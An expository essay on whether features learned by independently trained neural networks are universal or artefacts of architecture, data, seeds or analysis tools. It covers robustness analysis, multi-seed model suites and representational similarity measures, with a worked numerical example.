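# Comparing independently trained neural networks to tell universal features from artefacts of design

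## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and changing them little by little until the network performs some task well, so the people who built the network do not automatically know how it performs the task. Interpretability research examines the inside of a network to try to find out. One branch compares several networks that learned the same task separately, to distinguish what the task requires from what is peculiar to one network or one way of building networks.

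Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks of the same design to classify photographs. The networks differed only in their random starting values. On photographs outside the training set, their first guesses were correct between 58.65% and 58.84% of the time. Suppose a researcher examines one of the networks and finds a unit that responds to curved lines. The unit may be there because recognising objects requires detecting curves, or it may be an accident of that training run. The accuracies can't show which, because networks with quite different internal features could perform equally well.

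### The basic terms

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced AlexNet, the image classifier that Li and colleagues built on. It is the example for most of the terms here. *Training* is the repeated adjustment of the weights on examples. AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable values and was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The procedure took 128 photographs at a time, calculated which small change to each value would improve the answers, and made the change. The *objective* is the quantity that training pushes up or down, and it determines what counts as an improvement. For AlexNet, it was the average log-probability that the network gave to the correct label.

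The *architecture* is the plan of units and connections that the designer sets before training. AlexNet has eight *layers*, which are groups of units (also called neurons) that take input from the group before and pass output to the group after. The first layer slides 96 small filters, each 11 pixels square, across the image. The *seed* is the random number that fixes the starting weights and often the order of the training data. Krizhevsky and colleagues drew each starting weight from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A new seed gives new starting weights, while everything else about the network can stay the same.

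When a trained network receives an image, each unit produces a number, called its activation. A *representation* is the pattern of activations that a network produces at a given layer for a set of inputs. The competition that AlexNet entered supplied 50,000 validation images, and AlexNet's larger layers near the output have 4,096 units, so the representation of those images at one such layer is a table with 50,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Training the network from two different seeds gives two tables. There is no reason to expect column 17 of one to correspond to column 17 of the other, because reordering a layer's units, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Comparing networks therefore requires special methods.

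A *feature* is a property of the input that a network encodes, such as a curve. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of units in an early layer of InceptionV1, another image classifier, that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each unit at its own orientation. When the researchers rotated an image that activated one of these units, that unit's activation faded and the unit for the next orientation became active. Not every feature has its own unit. InceptionV1 also has a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the researchers could find no element common to all three. A network may instead encode a feature as a *direction*, meaning a weighted combination of many units, or as a small subspace spanned by several directions.

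Usage of the word "feature" varies. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply it to the carrier of a property and also require the carrier to have a causal influence on the model's behaviour. Distinguishing the property from its carrier helps when comparing networks, because two networks can encode the same property in different places.

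A *circuit* is a set of connected units that together carry out an identifiable step of a computation. A unit in one of the later layers of InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to wheels in the lower part of the image region it covers and to car windows in the upper part. The wheel detectors, the window detectors, the car detector and the weights between them make up a circuit.

A *universal feature* recurs across networks that differ in seed, architecture, objective or data, and it is universal only relative to the networks that have been compared. An *artefact* is a feature that appears because of a choice by the designer or the analyst and disappears when that choice changes.

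### From convergent learning to the universality hypothesis

Li and colleagues asked whether different neural networks learn the same representations, and used the term "convergent learning" for cases where they do. They paired units from different networks whose activations rose and fell together, and found a shared core of features, along with rarer features that one network had learned and another had not. They also found small groups of units that covered the same subspace in both networks, although the individual units within the groups differed.

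Five years later Olah and colleagues turned the question into a hypothesis, the last of three claims they labelled speculative: "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They compared their claims to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong, so they can hardly have considered their own settled. They called their evidence anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and units that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse detail in four architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network). Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet collection.

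Their account of what proper evidence would look like was perhaps more useful. A researcher would first have to establish what a feature responds to, then show that the same feature, and not just a correlated one, forms in many networks, and finally show that the same pattern of weights connects it to its neighbours in each. Correlation is a real concern because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would be active on much the same photographs, and a researcher comparing activations could easily take them for one feature.

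The evidence has since grown a good deal. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists studies that found similar representations across random starting weights, widths, architectures, training sets and objectives, and even between image and text networks. But most of these studies measure the similarity of whole representations, which does not by itself show that the same features and circuits recur.

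### Strong and weak universality

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two claims about what separately trained networks have in common. *Strong universality* is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. *Weak universality* is the claim that networks share underlying principles (the same kind of algorithm), but that each implements them with features and circuits that are to some degree arbitrary. The paper's experiments, on small networks trained to perform group operations such as modular addition, favoured the weak form. The networks consistently learned one general algorithm, but the particular components they used to carry it out varied with the random seed.

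Barez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a much wider literature. They consider weak universality supported and strong universality less so, because the evidence for the strong form is mainly similarity scores that recent studies have found to be fragile. But they define the two forms somewhat differently from Chughtai and colleagues. They take strong universality to mean that the representations themselves approach a shared canonical form, and they count recurring features and circuits as evidence for the weak form. Under Chughtai and colleagues' definition, features and circuits that recurred reliably would be evidence for the strong form. Readers who see a claim that strong universality has failed may therefore need to check which definition the writer is using.

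Two grades may also be too few. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that networks trained from two seeds learn the same features along different directions, and that a single rotation of the whole space aligns them. This would be a closer match than a shared algorithm but a looser one than identical features. *What, Where, and How* (2026) finds a different kind of partial match between two models of computer code. The models had built circuits for the same concepts, but they processed those concepts at different depths, and the circuits built up differently over the layers. Because the comparison covered only two models, it could not show which difference between their training runs was responsible.

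A separate dispute is about how to interpret the features that networks do *not* share. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of 2024, an ambitious version of universality, holds that capable systems all approach a single best representation of reality. On this view, anything that only one system has looks like noise or unfinished learning. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, that systems agree to the extent that they share architecture, training data and objectives, and that where systems differ, each may have a representation that suits its own task. They allow that some representations could be universal, and dispute only how common and important these are.

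Some of their evidence is persuasive, for example that most conventionally trained vision networks rely on texture where people rely on overall shape. They also cite systematic differences between networks with different random starting weights, but this evidence fits their position less well. Starting weights are not a demand that a network could adapt to, so those differences suggest only that a task can have several solutions of about the same quality. Still, their position matters in practice, because it implies that anyone who compares networks should try to explain the differences instead of averaging them away as error.

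### Why the answer matters

Understanding even one neural network is slow work. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and still wrote that they had only scratched the surface of a single vision model. If findings from one network apply to others, researchers could in time compile what they call a "periodic table of visual features" and look for those features in each new network. If findings mostly do not transfer, researchers would have to study every network afresh, and it would make sense to focus on a handful of models that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year."

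Whether features are universal also affects which networks are worth studying. Many researchers work on very small networks because they can hope to understand them completely. Chughtai and colleagues point out that insights from this work apply to the large models in practical use only if universality holds; otherwise the field would do better to develop automated methods for studying the large models directly. Universality is also of theoretical interest. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that behaviour common to many systems should depend mainly on what those systems have in common, and should therefore be simpler to describe than any one of them. If a network's internal structure mostly reflects its data, studying the network is also a way to learn about the data.

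Researchers disagree about how bad a negative answer would be. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that without universality, the effort to understand large language models would be practically doomed, because each network could use its own procedures for the same task. That seems too strong, since a correct account of a circuit in one network stays correct even if other networks lack that circuit. Olah and colleagues also say that a failure of universality would not be completely fatal to research on circuits.

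A version of the worry that applies within a single network is harder to dismiss. If small networks trained on one task can learn circuits that have nothing in common, then a large language model might contain many such circuits for the same task, and finding them could be combinatorially difficult. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes this problem but argues that the small networks that prompted the worry, which do modular addition, do have a common structure.

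### Where an artefact can come from

If a curve detector appears in all four of Li and colleagues' networks, the random seed is no longer a plausible explanation. But the networks shared a design, an objective and training photographs, and the same researchers examined them with the same methods. Any of these could explain the agreement.

*Architecture.* Krizhevsky and colleagues divided AlexNet between two graphics processors because it did not fit in one processor's 3 gigabytes of memory, and they let the halves communicate only at certain layers. In the first layer, black-and-white edge filters collected on one side and colour filters on the other. Voss and colleagues (2021) report in *Branch Specialization* that this sorting recurs consistently when AlexNet is retrained, even on a different collection of natural photographs. So a consequence of a hardware limit can recur in every retraining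 that keeps the same design. Li and colleagues removed the division from their own networks to study only the grouping that arises naturally. However, Voss and colleagues found that in InceptionV1, which has no such division in its first layers, colour filters and black-and-white filters already tend to connect to different units in the next layer, so the split in AlexNet may have sharpened a separation that would exist without it.

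The weights themselves can show the same dependence on design. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) describes a low-dimensional pattern shared by about 500 image networks with different training sets and starting weights, but the pattern is specific to their architecture.

*Objective.* Training preserves the distinctions that help with the objective, and others may be lost. Bosch and colleagues observe that a network trained to recognise dog breeds and one trained to detect tumours pick up different image features, and that neither is the better model of the world. (In that example the images differ along with the goal, which is the usual situation unless an experimenter deliberately holds one of them fixed.)

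Features can be artefacts of the training data. Networks trained on ImageNet have to distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog, and Olah and colleagues found many units in InceptionV1 for dogs' heads and other dog-related features. This doesn't mean that vision in general needs so many dog detectors.

Many researchers extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Barez and colleagues warn that the result is sensitive to the autoencoder's starting values and settings, and that without proper constraints its features may collapse, duplicate or absorb one another. An extracted feature may therefore be an artefact of the autoencoder rather than a property of the network under study.

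Searches for circuits have a similar weakness. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports fifteen searches in each of five language models, using three draws of inputs from each of five conditions. The connections shared by all of a model's circuits recovered 71.4% of the full circuits' accuracy in Pythia-70m, but only 13.7% in the larger Pythia-1.4b. Connections specific to one input condition achieved nothing on their own, so the shared connections matter. But in the larger model, most of the accuracy also required connections that a search included or left out depending on the inputs the analyst chose.

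## Choosing systems whose agreement means something

Finding the same feature in several networks is evidence that the task requires it, but the strength of that evidence depends on which networks researchers compare. Philosophers of science call this kind of reasoning *robustness analysis*. Researchers change how they obtain a result and trust it more if it still holds. The debate about when that extra trust is justified is useful here because it is mostly about agreement between things that have a lot in common.

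### Robustness analysis and the independence objection

The biologist Richard Levins proposed the method in 1966 for mathematical models of animal and plant populations. Because such models always contain false simplifications, he advised treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If the models lead to similar results, those results probably don't depend on the details of any one simplification. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" (quoted in *Robustness analysis*, a review of the debate by Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023).

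A standard example is the Volterra principle, which Schupbach discusses in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*. It holds that a poison that kills both predators and prey will leave prey more abundant relative to predators. The earliest models assumed, among other things, that the number of prey caught is proportional to the number of predators. Later models dropped some of these assumptions, for example by letting predators become full or prey take cover, and still gave the same result.

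William Wimsatt extended the idea in 1981 from models to experiments and measurements. He argued that agreement helps because, if each of *n* methods misleads with probability *p* and they fail independently, all of them mislead with probability *p* to the power *n*. Three independent methods that each mislead 20% of the time would all mislead at once only 0.8% of the time. But Wimsatt warned about "illusory robustness", which arises when researchers presume independence on weak evidence.

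Orzack and Sober raised this worry in 1993. Levins's method requires the models to share an assumption, so they can't be independent, and their agreement may reflect "something common among the frameworks and not something about the world". Likewise, if two networks share an architecture, finding a feature in one makes it more likely that the other has it too, whether or not the task requires it.

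One reply is that complete independence is too much to ask. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), answering a similar objection in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, argue that only the models' unrealistic assumptions, or "lies", have to be independent. They give the example of an economic model of why firms cluster in one place. Some versions assume that transport costs rise in a straight line with distance, others that a fraction of the goods "melts" on the way. Both assumptions are unrealistic, but there is no prior reason to think that they distort the result in the same way, so finding clustering under both is some evidence that it is not an artefact of either. This reasoning requires the assumptions that the models share to be reasonably realistic, and confidence rises only to the extent that researchers have varied the doubtful ones.

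Schupbach's reply does not require independence. He points out that even very good evidence fails the usual tests for independence. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, and later experimenters saw the same motion with other particles and liquids. An experiment with dust in water and one with dust in ethanol have almost everything in common, so a positive result in one makes a positive result in the other more likely. Physicists nevertheless counted both in favour of Einstein's explanation that moving molecules push the particles around.

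According to Schupbach (2018), the experiments were useful because each new one could rule out a rival explanation that the earlier ones had left open. One such explanation was that a vital drive in the pollen caused the motion. Testing more kinds of pollen could do little to weaken it, but the discovery that inorganic particles also moved was strong evidence against it.

Harris (2025) accepts this account for experiments like Brown's but argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that it fails for many comparisons of models. A climate model's output is a fact about the model, while the hypothesis of interest is about the climate. To explain why two models agree, we have to suppose that the climate is as they indicate and that both models are reliable. If the models rest on incompatible assumptions about clouds and those assumptions matter, both can be reliable only by luck. If the assumptions don't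 matter, the second model was bound to agree with the first, so running it rules out nothing.

Harris compares the second case to questioning a room of witnesses who have all committed to giving the same answer: after the first, the investigator learns nothing more. (She doesn't think that agreement between models is always worthless. If only one person in a room saw the murder, and the people in it have not colluded, it still helps to hear them all name the same suspect, although Schupbach's account can't say why.)

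Comparisons of neural networks are mostly closer to Brown's experiments than to climate modelling. A trained network is one of the systems under study, and the hypothesis that the task requires a feature directly explains why the network has it. The gap that Harris describes arises when someone argues from networks to something else, such as the brain. But her room of committed witnesses is still a fair analogy for retraining one design five times and asking whether the design is responsible for a feature.

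### What five agreeing systems are worth

An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on this. None of the numbers are measurements.

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in all five of the systems she examines. If the task forces the feature, each system shows it with probability 0.9, since training sometimes goes wrong and detection methods miss things. If the feature is an accident of each separate design, each system shows it with probability 0.5. Each system with the feature therefore favours the task explanation by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. For five separate designs these factors multiply, so the combined evidence favours the task explanation by 1.8⁵, or about 19 to 1.

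A system that lacks the feature changes the ratio more than a system that has it. Each system without the feature multiplies the ratio by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so if four systems had the feature and one lacked it, the ratio would be only about 2 to 1.

Now suppose that all five systems share an assumption that produces the feature as reliably as the task would. Each system then shows the feature with probability 0.9 under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Agreement among the systems doesn't change the odds, however many of them there are.

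A researcher usually doesn't know whether such an assumption exists. Suppose she starts with a 45% probability that the task causes the feature, 45% that separate accidents do, and 10% that an assumption shared by all her systems does. Suppose also that, if the shared assumption is the real cause, a system without it would show the feature with probability 0.1. Her probabilities should then change as follows.

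| Evidence | Task | Shared assumption | Separate accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Five systems agree | 78% | 17% | 4% |
| Twenty systems agree | 82% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| Five agree, and so does a sixth that lacks the shared assumption | 95% | 2% | 3% |

Adding one well-chosen system raises the figure for the task by about seventeen percentage points, whereas adding fifteen more systems of the same kind raises it by about four. No number of systems of the same kind could raise it above 82%. Houkes and colleagues make the same point about models, writing that there is "no strength in numbers here per se".

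### Rival causes of agreement

Besides the task, the main possible causes of agreement between networks are shared training data, architecture, learning dynamics and analysis tools. Training data explains why ImageNet networks develop dog detectors, and architecture explains why the same colour split recurs whenever researchers retrain AlexNet. Researchers dispute whether a shared design choice also explains the units resembling the brain's grid cells in networks trained to navigate. Shared learning dynamics and analysis tools are easier to overlook.

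*Learning dynamics.* Almost all the networks that researchers compare learned by gradient descent, which changes the weights in repeated small steps. In *When Representations Align*, van Rossem and Saxe (2024) present a theory suggesting that gradient descent alone could make very different architectures agree. They split a network at some layer into an encoder, which turns inputs into a representation, and a decoder, which turns the representation into outputs. They assume that the network is flexible enough for both parts to behave like arbitrary smooth functions, whatever the architecture. They then follow only two inputs whose representations lie close together, replace the encoder and decoder with straight-line approximations around those two points, and apply gradient descent to the approximations.

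Three quantities now describe the learning: the distance between the two representations, the distance between the two predicted outputs, and how well the predictions line up with the correct outputs. The architecture matters only through two constants, the effective speeds at which the encoder and the decoder learn. For small starting weights, the theory gives a simple result for the final distance *d* between the two representations:

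*d*² = *c* × (distance between the inputs) × (distance between the correct outputs)

Here *c* is the square root of the encoder's speed divided by the decoder's. Two inputs that need the same output have an output distance of zero, so their representations should merge. If the starting weights are large, the final distance between representations depends instead on the inputs and the random start.

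With the two constants fitted, the theory matched the learning curves of a 20-layer network and of variants with different connections and activation functions, all trained on two data points. It did less well on realistic data. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the predicted and actual distances among 100 images had a correlation of 0.70, which fell to 0.51 when van Rossem and Saxe left out the diagonal blocks of the distance table. The theory also failed for a two-layer network, which is too inflexible to meet the theory's main assumption, and they see no clear way to extend it to larger datasets. The theory therefore makes learning dynamics a serious candidate for explaining the agreement between large networks, but doesn't show that they are the explanation.

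It also suggests checking by changing the size of the starting weights. One of their experiments used tiny images of a blob, together with a signal indicating whether to report the blob's horizontal or vertical position. A five-layer network that started from small weights discarded whichever position was irrelevant, but the same network kept both when it started from large weights. The task, data and architecture were the same, so the task doesn't force a network to discard the irrelevant position. If every network in the comparison had started from small weights, discarding it would have looked universal.

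Another setting to vary is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights during training. A second theory, from the 2025 paper *Neural Thermodynamics*, attributes matching representations to the irreversibility of learning, which gradually erases information about the starting weights. One of the paper's theorems implies that weight decay breaks the match.

Networks can also appear to agree because the researcher's analysis method gives much the same output for any network. Saliency maps, for example, mark the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) cites an experiment in which several kinds of saliency map looked strikingly similar for trained networks and for untrained networks with random weights. Two trained networks compared using these maps would have appeared to agree, but that would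 have been little evidence of what either had learned.

Schuster and Boge conclude that checking one method against another is not enough, because several methods can agree and all be wrong. Each method must first be shown to give similar explanations for similar systems and different explanations for different ones. They propose this test for explanations of AI systems in general, but it also applies to comparisons between networks. If a tool finds a feature in ten trained networks and also in an untrained one, the ten findings are not evidence that training produced the feature.

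### Why seeds come first

The simplest design changes only the random seed, as Li and colleagues did with their four networks. It can show whether a feature is an accident of one training run, but not which factor shared by the runs causes it.

Researchers still need this design first, because it measures the *baseline variation*, which is how much networks differ when nobody has deliberately changed anything. Without that measurement, they can't tell whether two architectures differ more than two runs of the same architecture do.

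*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports experiments on whether language models benefit from training on an artificial bracket language before ordinary text. For one model with 3 billion parameters, the researchers repeated the comparison with three random seeds. The average gain on a set of practical tasks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so it clearly didn't depend on the seed. On a grammar test, however, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. The sign of that effect had also varied between data mixtures and model sizes. Someone with one run of each might have looked for an explanation in the mixtures, but changing the seed was enough to reverse the sign.

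Three collections of language models make such checks possible without new training.

| Suite | Runs | What varied | Saved stages of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25, at one size | Starting weights and order of the training data | 28 intermediate stages for five of the runs |
| PolyPythias | 50: ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters | Starting weights and composition of the training batches | 154 per run |
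| GPT-2 models from the Mistral project | 10: five seeds at each of two sizes | Random seed | About 600 per run |

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, built the first suite by training BERT, a widely used language model from Google, 25 times. They wanted to separate claims about one trained model from claims about the procedure that produced it, which most papers on BERT could not do because they relied on a single released copy. On most tests the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new runs, but it beat all of them on a test involving pairs of questions and did worse than all of them on a reading comprehension test. Its training setup differed slightly from theirs, which may explain part of this and means that the original is not strictly another run of the same procedure.

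PolyPythias, which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, introduced, adds 45 runs to five existing models of the Pythia family. Training followed a similar course with nearly every seed, and accuracy was generally consistent at each size. The individual answers were less so. The researchers compared each model's multiple-choice answers to those of the model with seed 0, using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. By the end of training it was about 0.5. (Some of this disagreement may just be guessing, since these are small models and many of the questions were hard for them.)

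Two of the fifty runs were outliers. Both had 410 million parameters, and in both the training error jumped suddenly and the model then performed poorly. A researcher who picked one of the ten runs of that size at random would have had a one in five chance of studying an abnormal model without knowing it. The GPT-2 suite has a similar problem. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used only four of the suite's five seeds because one of the medium-sized models has a known fault.

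In both MultiBERTs and PolyPythias, a new seed changes the starting weights and the data order together, so we can't tell which of the two caused a difference between runs. In PolyPythias, the seed also affects how the software cuts documents into training sequences, so two runs see different sequences, not just the same sequences in a different order. The models in both suites are also small. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a suite of ten runs of models with 7 billion parameters, but its intermediate stages were not public when they wrote.

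The number of runs also limits what a researcher can claim. A feature that occurs in only 37% of all possible runs would still appear in three out of three about 5% of the time. With ten runs, a feature that occurs in 74% of possible runs has about the same chance of appearing in all of them, and with the 25 runs of MultiBERTs, the figure rises to 89%. Three runs can therefore expose an unstable feature, but they are weak evidence that a feature is stable.

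### Changing the design

Once the baseline variation is known, a researcher can change one factor, such as the architecture, and hold the rest fixed. This controlled contrast needs several seeds for each version. If a feature appears in every run with one architecture and in no run with the other, the architecture determines whether it appears, at least in that setting.

Sellam and colleagues describe two designs. In a *paired* design, the researcher alters a copy of each of several trained models and compares it with the original, which cancels out much of the variation between seeds. This works when the change is further training or the removal of a component. An architecture usually has to be set before training, so comparing architectures needs an *unpaired* design, with separate groups of runs.

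In both cases they recommend estimating the uncertainty by resampling. The researcher draws new sets of seeds and test examples from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then recalculates the result, and does this many times. The spread of the results shows how far the conclusion depends on the particular seeds and examples. It is important to resample whole networks rather than pairs, because ten networks make 45 overlapping pairs, and treating these as separate observations would exaggerate the evidence.

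Changing only one factor can mislead, because its effect may depend on the others. Van Rossem and Saxe trained networks on a problem with four inputs and two possible outputs, where each output was shared by a pair of inputs. With small starting weights, both pairs merged in a 20-layer network, as the theory predicts, but only one pair merged in a two-layer network. A researcher who tested only 20-layer networks could easily conclude that small starting weights always merge both pairs.

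A full grid deals with this by training networks with every combination of factors. Three architectures, three datasets and two objectives make 18 combinations, or 90 runs with five seeds each. Changing one factor at a time from a single starting point would take 30 runs. A grid shows which effects hold throughout and which depend on the combination, but only for the factors and values it includes. If every network in it learns by gradient descent, the grid can't show whether gradient descent is responsible for a feature.

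Cost also limits how many systems researchers can compare. A grid of small recurrent networks can include 2,880 trained systems, but nobody could train that many large language models. In the bracket-language experiments, one set of runs with 3 billion parameters used about 1.07 trillion training tokens (word pieces), and the researchers could not afford to repeat every combination. They repeated the one their conclusions relied on most, which seems a sensible compromise.

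The remaining option is to collect models that others have already published. This takes little work and covers far more variety than one group could produce, with as many as 162 vision models in a single comparison. If a feature appears across a diverse collection, many explanations based on one particular design become unlikely. But differences between the models are hard to explain, because nobody controlled how their designs varied. Newer models tend to be larger, to have more training data and to use different training methods, all at once. Developers also tend to release models that work well, so a collection may reveal little about solutions that perform badly.

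### Why published models are not separate observations

A collection also contains fewer independent systems than it seems to. Models from one family typically share an architecture, a training recipe and most of their data. All the Pythia models, for example, learned from the same collection of English documents. A feature that appears in ten models from one family survives changes in size, but for most other questions the ten models are closer to one observation than to ten. In the illustrative calculation, if five systems came from two families, and either every model in a family had the feature or none did, the evidence would favour the task by 1.8 squared, about 3 to 1, instead of 19 to 1.

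Some models also share part of their training history. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) study how this affects predictions. They trained groups of small language models that started as a single model and then branched, each continuing with its own data order. The later the models branched, the less they disagreed, and the decline followed a regular curve. Models from fully separate runs disagreed more than the branched ones.

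They also explain why agreement between models is not reassuring. Averaging the group's predictions would remove one part of a model's avoidable error and leave the rest. Disagreement reveals only the part that averaging would remove, so comparing the models with each other cannot reveal an error they all share. Their results concern next-token prediction, not directly features, but the same reasoning applies to an artefact that every network in a comparison has.

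They also found that disagreement between predictions fell slowly as models grew, by roughly 17% to 37% for every tenfold increase in size. If the same is true of features, a seed baseline from small models would overstate the normal variation between large ones, so researchers should measure the baseline in models close to the size they are studying.

Models from different companies are not fully independent either. Developers of language models draw heavily on the public web, so two models with different architectures may have many of the same pages in their training data. A feature found in both could come from a peculiarity of those pages, such as a common template or a text that many sites copy. Adding a third model trained on the same pages would not help. It would be more useful to add one trained on text with little overlap, for example from a different period or kind of source.

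Training one model on another's outputs is a more direct problem. The second model may learn the first one's accidental habits from traces in those outputs. If a researcher then finds the same feature in both, the second model may have partly copied it from the first. How far internal features carry over in this way has to be tested, and it probably depends on how much of the second model's training text came from the first. Outsiders often can't find out how much did, because many developers don't publish their training data.

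When researchers know the history of the models, they can at least group them by how closely they are related before counting them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sort pairs of public language models into three groups: those that differ only in their seed, those with small changes to the recipe or data, and those with larger differences in data, training or architecture. They note that even some pairs in the last group share early training.

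## Measuring how similar two representations are

Recording two networks' activations for the same inputs gives two tables of numbers, with one column per unit. Subtracting one table from the other would be almost meaningless, because the order of the columns is arbitrary, the layers may have different numbers of units, and one network's activations may be larger throughout.

A similarity measure has to ignore some differences between representations. Its *invariances* are the changes to a representation that leave the measure's score the same. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, arrange the common ones in a hierarchy. Reordering the units is a special case of rotating or reflecting the space of activations, which is in turn a special case of applying an invertible linear map. Such a map may also stretch or shear the space, provided that another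 linear map can undo the change.

A similarity measure can be invariant to too many transformations. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations in which each axis runs between two opposites, such as "bright" and "dark". Rotating these representations would destroy their meaning, so a measure that ignored rotation would miss an important difference. Even ignoring the order of units can be a mistake at the output layer of a classifier, where each unit stands for a fixed class. A measure that ignored order could rate two classifiers as equivalent when one predicted "cat" with certainty and the other predicted "dog" with certainty.

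### The measures, from strict to permissive

*One-to-one neuron matching* pairs each unit in one network with a unit in the other so that the total correlation is as high as possible, then reports the average correlation of the pairs. This measure ignores little more than the order of the units and each unit's average activation and scale. For layers with different numbers of units, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, use *soft matching*, which lets a unit divide its match among several partners.

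*Procrustes distance* ignores rotation and reflection. A standard matrix calculation finds the rotation or reflection that brings one set of points closest to the other, and the Procrustes distance is what remains between them. Rotation and reflection preserve the distances between inputs, so the method compares the two sets as rigid shapes.

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) also ignores rotation, as well as overall scale. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks, and the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists it among the most widely used measures. The idea is to work out how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, and then to compare the two patterns of similarity. If X and Y are the two tables of activations, after subtracting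 each column's average, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here YᵀX is the table of dot products between every column of Y and every column of X, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the two layers can have different widths.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted combination of units in each network such that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs uncorrelated with those already found, and averages the correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to either network's representation does not change the score. *Linear regression* predicts each unit of one network from a weighted sum of the other's units, and its score is the fraction of variance the predictions explain. An invertible linear map can change this score only if it is applied to the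 predicted network.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, uses only the dissimilarities between a system's representations of pairs of inputs. The researcher lists these for each system and calculates the rank correlation between the lists. A high correlation means that the pairs fall in largely the same order of similarity in both systems.

The *mutual k-nearest-neighbour score* discards even more, keeping only who is near whom. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give it as

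score = (1/n) × Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

where n is the number of inputs, A(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in one network, and B(i) is the same set in the other. A score of 0.4 with k = 10 means that an input keeps four of its ten nearest neighbours on average, though some of that overlap would occur by chance.

A similarity measure can ignore too many differences between representations. Mutual information, a general measure of statistical dependence, ignores every invertible change, linear or not. Kornblith and colleagues consider it useless for comparing representations, because some networks never discard any information about the input. All the layers of such a network would count as equivalent, however much the network had reorganised the information.

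### A worked example with four inputs

Suppose that a layer with two units produces the following activations for four inputs:

X = (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1)

The first unit separates input 1 from input 2, and the second separates input 3 from input 4. In another network the same points appear rotated by 45 degrees, at (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71).

Every column has a mean of zero, so the correlation between two units is the dot product of their columns divided by the product of the columns' lengths. For the first unit of each network, the dot product and both lengths are 1.41, so the correlation is 1.41/(1.41 × 1.41) = 0.71. The second units also correlate at 0.71, and no other pairing gives a higher correlation.

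For CKA, XᵀX has 2 in both diagonal positions and 0 elsewhere, so its size is √8. The rotated network gives the same table. The four dot products between the networks are all 1.41 or −1.41, and their squares sum to 8, so CKA is 8/(√8 × √8) = 1. CCA is also 1, since weighted combinations of the rotated units recover each original unit exactly.

Suppose instead that the other network keeps the original axes but stretches the second one threefold: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 3), (0, −3). Each unit still correlates perfectly with its counterpart, and CCA is again 1 because dividing by three undoes the stretch. But the dot products between the networks are now 2 and 6, whose squares add to 40. The stretched network's table of dot products with itself has 2 and 18 on its diagonal, so its size is √328. CKA is therefore 40/(√8 × √328) = 0.78.

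| Measure | Rotated by 45 degrees | Second axis stretched threefold |
|---|---|---|
| Matched neurons (correlation) | 0.71 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0 | 2.83 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.78 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| RSA, with straight-line distances | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 2 | 1 | 0.75 |

In the rotated case, an analyst who had only matched neurons would conclude that the networks had learned related but different features. An analyst who used CKA or CCA would conclude that they had learned the same thing. The arrangement of the inputs is identical, but the individual units do not do the same job, because neither unit in the rotated network separates inputs 1 and 2 while ignoring the other two.

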